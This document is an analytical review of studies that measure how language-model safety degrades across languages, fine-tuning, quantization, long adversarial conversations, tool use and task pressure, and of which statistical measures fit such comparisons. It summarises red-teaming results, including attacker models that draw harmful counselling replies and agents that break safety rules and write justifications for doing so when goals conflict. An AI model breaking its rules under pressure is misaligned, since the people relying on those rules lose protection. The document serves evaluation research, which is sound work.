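In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) adapted item response theory to measure degradation directly. They tested 16 models from five developers, most at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in all. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

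Their equation for the log-odds of a safe response from configuration j to prompt i in language L is

log-odds = αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)].

- θⱼ is the configuration's latent safety in English.
- δⱼL is how much that configuration's safety changes in language L.
- βᵢ is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L for every configuration and prompt.
- τᵢL is any further difficulty that this particular prompt has in language L.
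- αᵢ is the prompt's discrimination.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Switching from English to another language therefore changes the log-odds by αᵢ(δⱼL − γL − τᵢL). For two configurations A and B answering the same prompt, γ and τ cancel, which leaves

A's change − B's change = αᵢ(δ_AL − δ_BL).

A brittleness comparison needs this difference of differences, and only the model-by-language term δ contributes to it. The values of δ had a standard deviation of 0.38. On a prompt of average discrimination (2.72), a gap of that size between two configurations changes the odds of a safe response by a factor of about 2.8. But discrimination ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, so the same gap changes the odds by a factor of 1.1 on the least discriminating prompt and about 22 on the most discriminating one. The equation also assumes that a configuration's δ has the same sign on every prompt, so it can't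 represent a model that becomes safer on some topics and less safe on others.

Several combinations of values can give the same predictions. For example, the predictions don't change if γ for Swahili and every configuration's δ for Swahili all rise by 1. The responses can therefore show whether one model degrades more than another in Swahili, but the split between γ and δ depends on the priors.

Zhang and colleagues needed anchors to distinguish γ from τ. Anchors are prompts whose difficulty relative to other prompts stays about the same in every language. They considered only prompts with safety rates between 5% and 95%, and kept the 40 that changed least between English and the other languages. Without those limits, prompts that almost no model fails could seem stable even if their difficulty changed. If a prompt's safety rate is 99.9% in English and 99.5% in Thai, its log-odds have fallen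 by 1.6, but it would take many responses to detect the drop.

The anchors are less reliable when a pressure makes many prompts harder at once. In a simulation where half the prompts became harder by the same amount, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts that had changed, compared with 50% for a random choice. When equal numbers of prompts became easier and harder, only 4% of the chosen anchors had changed. Choosing changed prompts as anchors has less effect on comparisons between models, because the models share the same γ and τ.

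Of the 61 configurations, 22 were most vulnerable in English, contrary to the usual expectation that safety is worst in languages with little training data. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. The count stayed between 19 and 22 with a different reference language. But configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, and when each model was counted with only one configuration, 6 of 16 models were most vulnerable in English. On another dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were most vulnerable in English, including eight GPT configurations and fewer Grok configurations than on the first.

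Across all Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Excluding responses that showed incomprehension, which might be mistaken for safe ones, changed Grok's failure rates by less than a percentage point. Many GPT configurations, by contrast, failed most often in Swahili or Javanese. Changes in opposite directions remain opposite under any change of scale that preserves order. The raw failure rates give the same count of 22, so this finding doesn't depend on the equation.

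### Predicting a language the equation has not seen

To test the equation, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to nine languages and predicted which responses would be safe in the tenth. The average AUC was 0.875. Predicting from each configuration's average safety rate alone gave 0.701, and any method that needed data from the missing language did no better than chance (0.5).

This is good evidence that a model's latent safety and a prompt's difficulty carry over between languages, but not evidence about δ, because a model's change in a language cannot be estimated without responses in that language. Including τ made no difference for the same reason. The comparison also left out an obvious alternative, each prompt's average safety rate in the other nine languages. That alternative might do well, since prompts explained more than models did when the team held out random responses. In that test,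 the AUC was 0.894 for the average for each prompt and language, 0.701 for the average for each configuration, and 0.939 for the full equation.

When the team held out all the configurations from one developer, the simple average for each prompt and language did better than the full equation, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.834. Even a high AUC wouldn't show that equal steps in θ are equal amounts of safety, because AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities.

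### When pressure changes the question

A pressure can also change what a prompt measures. One English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali translation asks how to warm the car. Only 43% of responses to the Bengali version counted as safe, and its τ of 8.2 was the second largest in the study. A model that answers the altered question helpfully may be no less safe than it was in English.

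Such errors were uncommon. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found 40 to be poor or unintelligible, and translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Including τ keeps a bad translation from counting against a whole language, but it can't fully protect a comparison between models because it assumes that a translation affects all of them equally. If one model infers the intended meaning and refuses while another answers literally, the estimate of δ can include part of that difference.

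Other pressures can alter a prompt just as much. For example, a jailbreak that encodes a request tests both whether the model can decode the request and whether it refuses.

### One kind of safety or several?

Using a single θ also means assuming that safety is one trait. Zhang and colleagues found support for this in their main dataset, where the largest factor behind the responses was about seven times as strong as the next. In the other dataset the ratio was 3.3, barely above their cut-off of 3. But both datasets contain mostly harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of safe behaviour.

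*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, with eight benchmarks given to 192 models. The team consists of independent researchers and members of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They fitted a separate equation to each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of underlying traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

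One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | Relation to refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Almost none (0.01) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Moderate correlation (0.65) |

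The evidence for a third factor is weaker than for the first two, since one of the statistical criteria indicated only two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" well established. They chose the factors' names to summarize which benchmarks go together, and they caution that nobody has yet validated these traits.

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests. A pressure that makes a model refuse fewer requests of all kinds would therefore lower its latent safety on HarmBench and raise it on OR-Bench-Hard. The average of the two could stay the same even if the model's behaviour changed a lot.

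So a loss of latent safety has to refer to a particular trait. If a pressure makes one model less strict and another less truthful, the estimates don't show which lost more safety, because the unit for each trait depends on how widely the tested models differ in it. Even three factors may be too few for studying brittleness, because they describe how models differ from one another, and a pressure could change a single model in ways that have little to do with those differences.

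### The curve is an assumption

Researchers can check the shape of the curve against some alternatives. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried a version in which even the least safe model has some chance of passing a prompt. This version fitted better on HarmBench by one criterion, perhaps because the judge was lenient, but not on the other seven benchmarks.

No such check can show that equal steps in θ are equal losses of safety. Replacing θ with exp(θ) and adjusting the curves to match would leave every predicted response unchanged. Models C and D, which each lost 2 units of θ, would then have lost 128 and 6 units. The logistic form makes log-odds convenient, but both versions fit the data equally well.

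Followers of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch have a reason to prefer log-odds. If all prompts have equal discrimination, the gap between two models in log-odds is the same on every prompt, so the comparison doesn't depend on which prompts the tester chose. *How Interaction Denies Objectivity* argues that adding a discrimination parameter destroys this property. But safety prompts don't seem to have equal discrimination. Zhang and colleagues got a better fit when discrimination could vary, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. (A criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily still favoured it on seven.)

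Choosing the wrong curve can create differences in brittleness that don't exist. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes in which two factors, x and z, had separate effects on the log-odds and no interaction:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z.

They then analysed the outcomes with ordinary linear regression, which assumes that effects add up in percentage points. A series approximation of the logistic curve contains the term −β₀β₁β₂xz/8, which appears in the regression as a false interaction. The term vanishes when β₀ is 0, which corresponds to an average rate of about 50%. If x stands for the safer model and z for the pressure, and most responses are safe, the false interaction makes the safer model look more robust.

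When β₀ was 2, which makes about 88% of outcomes positive, linear regression found false interactions far too often, and even more often in larger samples. Logistic regression kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. Domingue and colleagues also cite a real study of depression in which linear regression found an interaction between genetic risk and trauma, but logistic regression did not.

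Logistic regression worked in the simulation because the simulated data followed a logistic curve. Domingue and colleagues also simulated scores on a scale with unequal steps, and these produced false interactions too. They know of no general way to detect or correct this problem, since researchers rarely know how the steps differ. Safety testers don't know this either. In the earlier example, where an unusual request format disables a fifth of each model's refusals, a logistic analysis would show an interaction of 1.39 in log-odds, and more data would only make it look more certain.

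Results for individual prompts can help distinguish these accounts. Suppose a pressure lowers a model's refusal rate from 50% to 40% on its borderline prompts. If the pressure shifts the log-odds of every prompt equally, the model should still refuse 98.5% of the time on prompts it previously refused 99% of the time. If the pressure instead disables a fifth of refusals regardless of the prompt, that rate should fall to 79%. Before choosing a scale, a tester could group prompts by their baseline refusal rate and check which prediction is closer, using separate runs to form the groups and to measure the loss.

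## Do published comparisons show that safer models are more brittle?

Many papers publish figures that can test whether safer models are more brittle, but few say outright that they are. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes the claim for one kind of pressure, further training in the opposite direction, and calls the effect rebound: "the more positive the post-trained models' performance, the more negative it becomes". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates the finding to say that more deeply aligned models return faster to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. The proposed explanation compares a model to a spring that pulls back harder the further safety training stretches it from its pretrained state.

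The claim that safer models are more brittle could mean only that they lose more safety, and whether they do depends on how researchers measure the loss. It could also mean that safer models end up less safe than models that started below them. In that case, the safer models have lost more on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order.

The rebound experiments trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started higher, fell faster at first and ended lower. Only the lower ending is strong evidence for the claim, because if all models are heading for the same level, those that start higher must fall faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found such a common level. When it trained models towards positive sentiment and then reversed the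 training, all of them quickly returned to the baseline, however long the first stage had lasted.

### Adding safety training to the same model

The fairest test compares versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model had an ordinary chat version and two versions trained further to refuse harmful requests, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. The researchers then fine-tuned all six versions on harmless examples from two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The table shows their failure rates on a benchmark of harmful requests.

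| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

In all four comparisons, the version with 256 extra examples starts safer than the ordinary one and ends less safe. The published rates are consistent with a test of 330 prompts, on which chance could produce a gap of about 6 or 7 points. The two Alpaca gaps (10 and 9 points) are larger than that, but the two Dolly gaps are not.

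The researchers also fine-tuned on 5,000 Alpaca examples and tried two gentler training methods, for a total of 12 Alpaca conditions across the two models. The version with 256 extra safety examples ended less safe than the ordinary one in 8 of the 12, and the version with 10,000 did so in 3. One of the gentler methods, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After LoRA training on 100 examples, the ordinary Llama's failure rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4%, while the rate for the version with 256 extra safety examples rose from 0% to 24.5%. A small amount of extra safety training therefore often made a model more fragile on any scale that preserves order.

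If the rebound claim is right, 10,000 safety examples should make a model more fragile than 256. But the version with 10,000 ended safer in 10 of the 12 conditions. This does not directly refute the claim, because the fine-tuning was harmless and did not reverse the safety training. The result also depends on which harmless examples the researchers used. When they chose 100 that were least likely to conflict with safety, one selection method gave Llama failure rates of 53% to 55% for all three versions. Another gave 66.7% with no extra safety examples, 61.8% with 256 and 70.6% with 10,000, which reverses the order of the two safety-trained versions. Each figure in the main results averages only two training runs, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found surprisingly large differences in safety after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

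Llama with 10,000 extra safety-training examples was less brittle than the ordinary version by two measures and more brittle by two others. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the ordinary version's rate of safe responses fell by 69 percentage points, a 74% relative drop, while the safety-trained version's fell by 60 points, a 60% relative drop. The ordinary version's failure rate rose 12-fold, and its log-odds of a safe response fell by 3.8. Neither of these two measures has a finite value for the safety-trained version because it had no observed failures at baseline, but its true baseline failure rate could have been as high as about 0.9%. Even then, its failure rate would have risen 66-fold and its log-odds would have fallen by 5.1.

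A large loss of safety can also be easy to reverse. After a model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, training it on ten safety examples brought its failure rate back to 0%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning leaves a model's ability to recognise harm largely intact but disrupts the step in its final layers that turns recognition into refusal.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, ran a similar comparison with different pressures. They gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of extra safety training. They then stored both the ordinary version and this one at lower precision, or added random noise to their weights or activations (the internal signals a model computes as it runs). The table uses the verdicts of one of their three judges. Each cell lists the ordinary version first and the version with extra safety training second. The two versions' baseline failure rates were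 10.7% and 6.7%, respectively.

| Pressure | Failure rates under pressure | Absolute drops (points) | Failure ratios | Falls in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 21.0%, 9.0% | 10.3, 2.3 | 2.0, 1.3 | 0.80, 0.32 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7%, 14.7% | 15.0, 8.0 | 2.4, 2.2 | 1.06, 0.88 |
| Noise in weights | 16.7%, 12.0% | 6.0, 5.3 | 1.6, 1.8 | 0.52, 0.65 |
| Moderate noise in activations | 20.3%, 15.3% | 9.7, 8.7 | 1.9, 2.3 | 0.76, 0.93 |
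| Strong noise in activations | 25.7%, 21.1% | 15.0, 14.4 | 2.4, 3.2 | 1.06, 1.32 |

The version with extra safety training was safer under every pressure, so the two versions never change rank. Across 15 comparisons (five pressures, each scored by three judges), the safer version lost fewer points in 14 and a smaller share of its safe responses in all 15. But its failure ratio was smaller in only 6, and its log-odds fell by less in only 7. Depending on the measure, these results could support the claim that safety training makes a model more robust or that it makes little difference. The failure ratios and log-odds are also imprecise because there were few baseline failures, about 20 and 32 if the test had 300 prompts, as the rates suggest.

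A second stage of the same experiment avoids the problem. Liu and colleagues refined the safety-trained version by repeatedly testing small random changes to its weights and adjusting the model based on the results. The baseline failure rate, scored by the same judge, barely changed, going from 6.7% to 7.0%. Under pressure, the refined version failed less often in 13 of the 15 comparisons, by 1 to 7 points. Because the baselines nearly match, the choice of measure hardly matters. The gains are small, but they suggest that developers can make safety more durable without making the model safer at baseline.

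### Attacks that bring every model to the same level

If an attack is strong enough to make almost every model fail, the model that was safest before the attack must show the largest rise in failures. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental health counsellors. A second language model plays a client in a conversation of up to ten turns and tries to draw out harmful replies, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. A judge scores the harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counts as a failure. If the counsellor doesn't fail, the system revises the client's approach and tries again, up to five times.

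The paper reports that "the gain is largest for models most refusal-prone at the seed stage" (the first attempt). This comparison covers only GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5, but the published rates for all eight models allow a fuller check.

| Model | Failures, first attempt | Failures after refinement | Absolute drop in safety (points) | Relative loss | Failure ratio | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
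| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.9% | 91.4% | 38.5 | 81.7% | 1.73 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.9% | 92.2% | 33.3 | 81.0% | 1.57 | 2.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.3% | 94.3% | 34.0 | 85.6% | 1.56 | 2.39 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | 64.9% | 94.3% | 29.4 | 83.8% | 1.45 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 97.0% | 26.2 | 89.7% | 1.37 | 2.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.2% | 97.0% | 20.8 | 87.4% | 1.27 | 2.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 97.0% | 18.1 | 85.8% | 1.23 | 2.16 |
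| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3% | 99.7% | 12.4 | 97.6% | 1.14 | 3.88 |

The first-attempt failure rates span 34 points, but the final ones span only 8. Because the models end at similar rates, the rise in each model's failure rate depends mostly on where it started, and its correlation with baseline safety is 0.997. The failure ratio ranks the models in exactly the order of their baselines for the same reason. By relative loss and log-odds, however, Gemma 4 lost the most safety, although it was the least safe to begin with. Its log-odds are very uncertain because only about 3 in 1,000 of its conversations remained safe. No model that started safer than another ended less safe.

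Describing the low-failure models as "refusal-prone" is also misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the highest refusal rate on the first attempt, at 83.2%, yet its failure rate rose by only 18 points. MiniMax, whose failure rate rose most, tied for the lowest refusal rate, at 15.7%. Haiku's refusal and failure rates add up to far more than 100%, so many of its conversations apparently contained both a refusal and a failure.

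The procedure pushes models towards similar final failure rates, because the system stops as soon as a model fails and tries again when it doesn't. If each attempt were independent and had the same failure rate as the first, even MiniMax would fail at least once in five attempts 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some clients and topics are harder than others, but part of the rise in failures must come from repetition alone.

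Another test in the same paper shows how much the ranking depends on the models' starting failure rates. Lee and colleagues ran three of the models without back-and-forth conversation and found failure rates of 50.4% for GPT-3.5, 14.5% for Llama and 16.0% for Gemini. The full system, with conversation, raised these rates to between 92% and 98%, an increase of 47 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 77 for Llama and 82 for Gemini. Refinement produced the reverse order, raising GPT-3.5's rate most and Gemini's least. Gemini looks the most fragile of the three in one comparison and the most robust in the other, mainly because its starting failure rate differed between the two.

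### Agents with similar starting points

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared models alone with agents that could look things up. One experiment tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia. The table gives refusal rates on a bias test, which asks questions such as whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries.

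| Gemma 3 size | Alone | With Wikipedia | Absolute drop (points) | Relative loss | Failure ratio | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 94% | 37% | 57 | 61% | 10.5 | 3.28 |
| 4B | 97% | 57% | 40 | 41% | 14.3 | 3.19 |
| 12B | 97% | 63% | 34 | 35% | 12.3 | 2.94 |
| 27B | 96% | 73% | 23 | 24% | 6.8 | 2.18 |

Three measures rank the models in the same order, with larger models losing less. The failure ratio differs only in where it places the smallest model, because that model's baseline failure rate was 6% rather than 3%. The 27B model started a point below the 4B and 12B models and ended well above both, so those two lost more than the 27B model on any order-preserving scale. The final gap between the 4B and 12B models is too small to interpret, since the 4B model scored 57% in this run and 52% in a separate one.

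The pattern was similar on 200 harmful prompts. The four model sizes refused 99% to 100% of them without Wikipedia, but with it they refused 68%, 78%, 87% and 94%, from smallest to largest. Across all four benchmarks in the study, the 27B model degraded least by every measure with a finite value. Yu and colleagues say the results suggest "that scale enhances robustness", but stress that a gap remains even for the largest model.

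Comparing models with similar baselines can't show whether safer models are more brittle, but baselines varied more on one of the benchmarks, which tested harmful web tasks. The 1B model refused 82% of the time on its own and 24% with Wikipedia, while the other three models fell from 90–92% to 57–70%. The 1B model, the least safe at baseline, degraded the most by absolute drop, relative loss and log-odds. The failure ratio was the only metric by which another model, the 12B, degraded the most.

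The same study also tested five models from different developers with tools for searching the open web. With one of these tools, the correlations between a model's baseline refusal rate and the points it lost were −0.1 and 0.5 on the two bias tests, and −0.2 and 0.7 on the two harm tests. Five models are too few to establish a correlation, but the safer ones here did not consistently lose more.

### Agents under task pressure

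An agent can also break a safety rule because the rule keeps it from reaching its goal. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which following the rules made success difficult or impossible. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without booking a flight, and no train would arrive in time. The safety score is the share of applicable rules that an agent follows at each step, averaged over the task. Log-odds are only a rough guide here because this score is not a share of prompts.

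| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | Absolute drop (points) | Relative loss | Failure ratio | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 16.6 | 23.3% | 1.57 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 22.4 | 32.4% | 1.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 13.0 | 28.4% | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 3.4 | 7.9% | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 10.4 | 24.4% | 1.18 | 0.45 |

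The two models that followed the most rules at first also lost the most points. GPT-4o, which started highest, ranks second most brittle by points lost but fourth by relative loss. Across the five models, baseline adherence correlates at 0.95 with the failure ratio, 0.83 with both the absolute drop and the fall in log-odds, and 0.47 with relative loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the most on all four measures, but it still followed more rules under high pressure than Qwen3-32B did under low pressure. Because the two models' adherence ranges don't overlap, these figures aren't enough to tell which lost more of an underlying tendency to follow rules.

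The comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o is more informative. They started 2 points apart and ended 8 apart, and Gemini lost more by every measure. Sehwag and colleagues, using different tasks, also describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as failing much faster at low pressure and GPT-4o as weakening more gradually.

Jiang and Tang attribute the losses to reasoning ability rather than safety. They conclude that "susceptibility to pressure correlates with reasoning capability", because capable models produce justifications for breaking the rules. As evidence, they had GPT-4o score how strongly each model's written reasoning justified breaking a rule. The correlation between these scores and the points lost is only about 0.5, and Llama-3-70B had a middling score but the smallest loss. They also asked two agents to check their own plans for violations. This increased GPT-4o's loss from 16.6 to 18.0 points but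 reduced Qwen3-32B's from 13.0 to 12.2, and the paper gives no margins of error for either change.

The science agents described earlier provide a clear case of a safer model losing more. GPT-5.5 started out safer than GPT-5.2 but became less safe than it in one of the chemistry harnesses. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* also reports that GPT-5.2's explicit refusals rose from 10% to 40% in that harness as its attack success rate fell. Each rate comes from a single run on 50 prompts, but the reversal is large. Still, one pair of models doesn't establish a general rule.

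### Long conversations

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models in conversations with a user who kept pursuing the same harmful aim. They used two opening prompts, one asking for specialised medical advice and the other for information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, judged every response, and the table shows the share it judged safe.

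| Opening prompt | Model | First response | Sixth response | 51st response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Medical | Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Weapons | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Weapons | GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Weapons | Gemma-4-26B | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The medical prompt gives only weak support to the claim that safer models are more brittle. Llama starts above GPT-OSS and ends below it, but in the shorter conversations each model's rate of safe first responses is based on only 20 responses, two from each of ten runs. The gap between Llama's 100% and GPT-OSS's 90% is therefore two responses, which chance could easily produce. The table for the longer conversations gives the same starting rates. By the 51st response, Llama had lost more percentage points than Gemma (78 against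 70), but Gemma had lost a larger share of its starting rate (82% against 78%). On the weapons prompt, all three models started at 100%, and Llama lost the least.

The models also talked to different users, because a second copy of each model played its user. A model may have lost less safety because its copy was less persuasive. Salmani and Lewis say they did not set out to rank the models. Their design is better suited to supporting their main finding, that safety on the first response doesn't guarantee safety later. All six combinations lost at least 56 points by the 51st response.

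*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of agents on long tasks, offers some evidence that safer models are less brittle. It measured how often an agent that first refused a harmful request later carried it out. Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of cases, and 8% of those refusals later failed. GPT-4o refused at first in 57%, and more than a quarter of those failed. Claude therefore lost about 6 refusals per 100 cases, and GPT-4o lost at least 14. If every case without a lasting refusal counts as a failure, GPT-4o has the larger loss on all four measures. However, this way of counting somewhat favours safer models, since a model that refuses partly by chance is more likely to comply on a later turn.

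Two studies of medical conversations found larger losses among stronger models, though neither measured whether models refused harmful requests. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether models would keep declining to choose an answer while a user suggested wrong ones. The larger models lost the most, some by 30 to 50 points. The paper attributes this partly to a floor effect, because the smaller models were already close to chance. When models instead had to keep a correct answer, the larger ones were the most resilient.

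*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored the quality of answers to patients' questions from 0 to 100. Between the first question and the first follow-up, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 to 59.0 and GPT-4o from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 lost twice as many points, but it still scored higher after its fall than GPT-4o did at the start, so a change of scale could reverse which model appears to degrade more. Claude Haiku's fall is harder to dismiss because it started above GPT-4o, at 72.3, and lost 25 points by the second follow-up, ending below the level at which GPT-4o had roughly settled.

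### Which findings depend on the measure?

The OASIS, context-flip, quantization and multilingual studies discussed earlier don't reveal a general rule either.

In the table below, a finding is robust if the lines cross or all four measures agree, dependent if the measures disagree, and undecidable if the published figures can't support a comparison on any measure. Some of the robust findings show a safer model losing more safety, one shows a safer model losing less, and others show models with similar baselines losing very different amounts.

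| Study | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Resist Alignment* | Models with more positive training start higher and end lower | Robust as reported, though a similar experiment found a common end point |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Models with 256 extra safety examples lose more than ordinary ones | Robust in the 8 of 12 conditions where the lines cross |
| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples loses less than the ordinary version after 100 Alpaca examples | Dependent: true by absolute drop and relative loss, false by the other two |
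| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | 10,000 safety examples protect a model better than 256 | Undecidable: both baselines are 0%, and the order changes with the fine-tuning data |
| Liu and colleagues | Extra safety training reduces the loss from compression and noise | Dependent: true by relative loss, often false by failure ratio and log-odds |
| Liu and colleagues | Refinement reduces the loss without improving the baseline | Robust in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the gains are small |
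| Lee and colleagues | Refined attacks affect initially safer models most | Dependent: true by absolute drop and failure ratio, false by relative loss and log-odds |
| Yu and colleagues | The largest Gemma model loses least on the bias test | Robust |
| Jiang and Tang | The models that follow most rules at first lose most | Dependent: GPT-4o ranks fourth of five by relative loss |
| Jiang and Tang | Gemini 2.5 Pro loses more than GPT-4o | Robust |
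| *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* | GPT-5.5 loses more than GPT-5.2 in a chemistry harness | Robust |
| Salmani and Lewis | Llama loses more than GPT-OSS on the medical prompt | Undecidable: the baselines rest on 20 responses, and the simulated users differ |
| *BLINDSPOT* | Claude Opus 4.6 loses less than GPT-4o | Robust, if every case without a lasting refusal counts as a failure |
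| *Stop Listening to Me!* | Larger models lose more of their willingness to abstain | Undecidable: smaller models start near the floor |

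## Which measure should a comparison report, and how should it be designed?

Many published findings about brittleness hold on some measures but not others, so a tester has to choose which to report. The tester can usually choose based on what the comparison is for, because each kind of decision depends on a particular number.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Suppose a company expects a million harmful requests a year and is choosing between two invented models. Under pressure, model A's safety rate falls from 98% to 90%, and model B's falls from 70% to 55%. The table assumes that every request arrives under pressure.

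| Question | Number that answers it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many extra unsafe responses will the pressure cause? | Absolute drop × requests | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| Is the model safe enough to release? | Failure rate under pressure | 10% | 45% |
| How far off is a forecast based on past failures? | Failure ratio | 5 times too low | 1.5 times too low |
| Whose safety training is more durable? | Loss on a scale that evidence supports | Unclear | Unclear |

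Usually only some requests involve the pressure being tested. If the pressure is a switch to Hindi and 5% of requests are in Hindi, the switch causes 4,000 extra unsafe responses a year from A and 7,500 from B, bringing A's yearly total to 24,000 and B's to 307,500. These figures treat all unsafe responses as equally harmful and assume that real requests resemble the benchmark's. A company that can grade severity should weight the responses by it before adding them up.

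A release decision depends on the failure rate under pressure, not on the size of the drop. If the company will accept a failure rate of up to 5%, a model whose safety rate falls from 99.9% to 96% passes, but one that stays at 90% fails. Because the measured failure rate is an estimate, the company should compare its limit with the upper end of that rate's confidence interval.

The failure ratio matters to anyone who plans from past failure counts. A company that had seen A fail 20,000 times a year might hire enough reviewers for 20,000 incidents and then face 100,000, five times as many. B's failures would rise by more, from 300,000 to 450,000, but that is only 1.5 times as many. A's record is therefore a worse guide to its behaviour under pressure than B's, even though A is the safer model.

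Durability is the hardest property to compare, because the result depends on how the pressure reduces safety. Unless the models' lines cross or their baselines match, a tester needs evidence, such as how the loss of safety varies between easy and hard prompts, to justify a common scale.

Rohrer and Arslan (2021) use a simulated example to show how a decision can determine which scale to use. A company tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site employees and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote employees. The fall is larger for on-site employees in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote employees in relative terms (76% against 30%) and in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59).

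If the company wants to keep as many people as possible during a pandemic, it should mentor on-site workers, because that prevents more resignations. But if the pandemic caused the high resignation rate among on-site workers and is about to end, the company may do better to mentor remote workers, whose underlying inclination to quit fell further, provided the effect carries over to normal conditions. A developer faces a similar problem when applying a training method to a model with a different baseline, because the percentage-point change measured on the old model may not apply.

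### The dispute in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have long argued over the same measures, which they call the risk difference (the absolute change in risk), the risk ratio or relative risk (the factor by which risk changes), and the odds ratio (the factor by which odds change). Much of the dispute is about portability, meaning whether a measure stays the same across groups with different baseline risks. Doctors rely on portability when they apply a trial's result to patients at higher or lower risk than the participants.

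In *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argue for odds ratios. If the odds ratio stays fixed, the risk ratio moves towards 1 as the outcome becomes more common, so a risk ratio near 1 may reflect a common outcome rather than a weak treatment. Across 140,620 trials, they found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was. They recommend summarising a treatment's effect as an odds ratio, then converting it to an absolute risk for each baseline.

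The choice can change medical advice. One meta-analysis, which combined several trials of a hormone treatment for prostate cancer, gave an odds ratio of 0.64 for death from the disease and a risk ratio of 0.75. For men with a 5% risk of dying, the odds ratio implies that doctors must treat 58 men to prevent one death, and the risk ratio implies 80. (Doi and colleagues attach these figures to a risk of 10%, but they fit 5%.)

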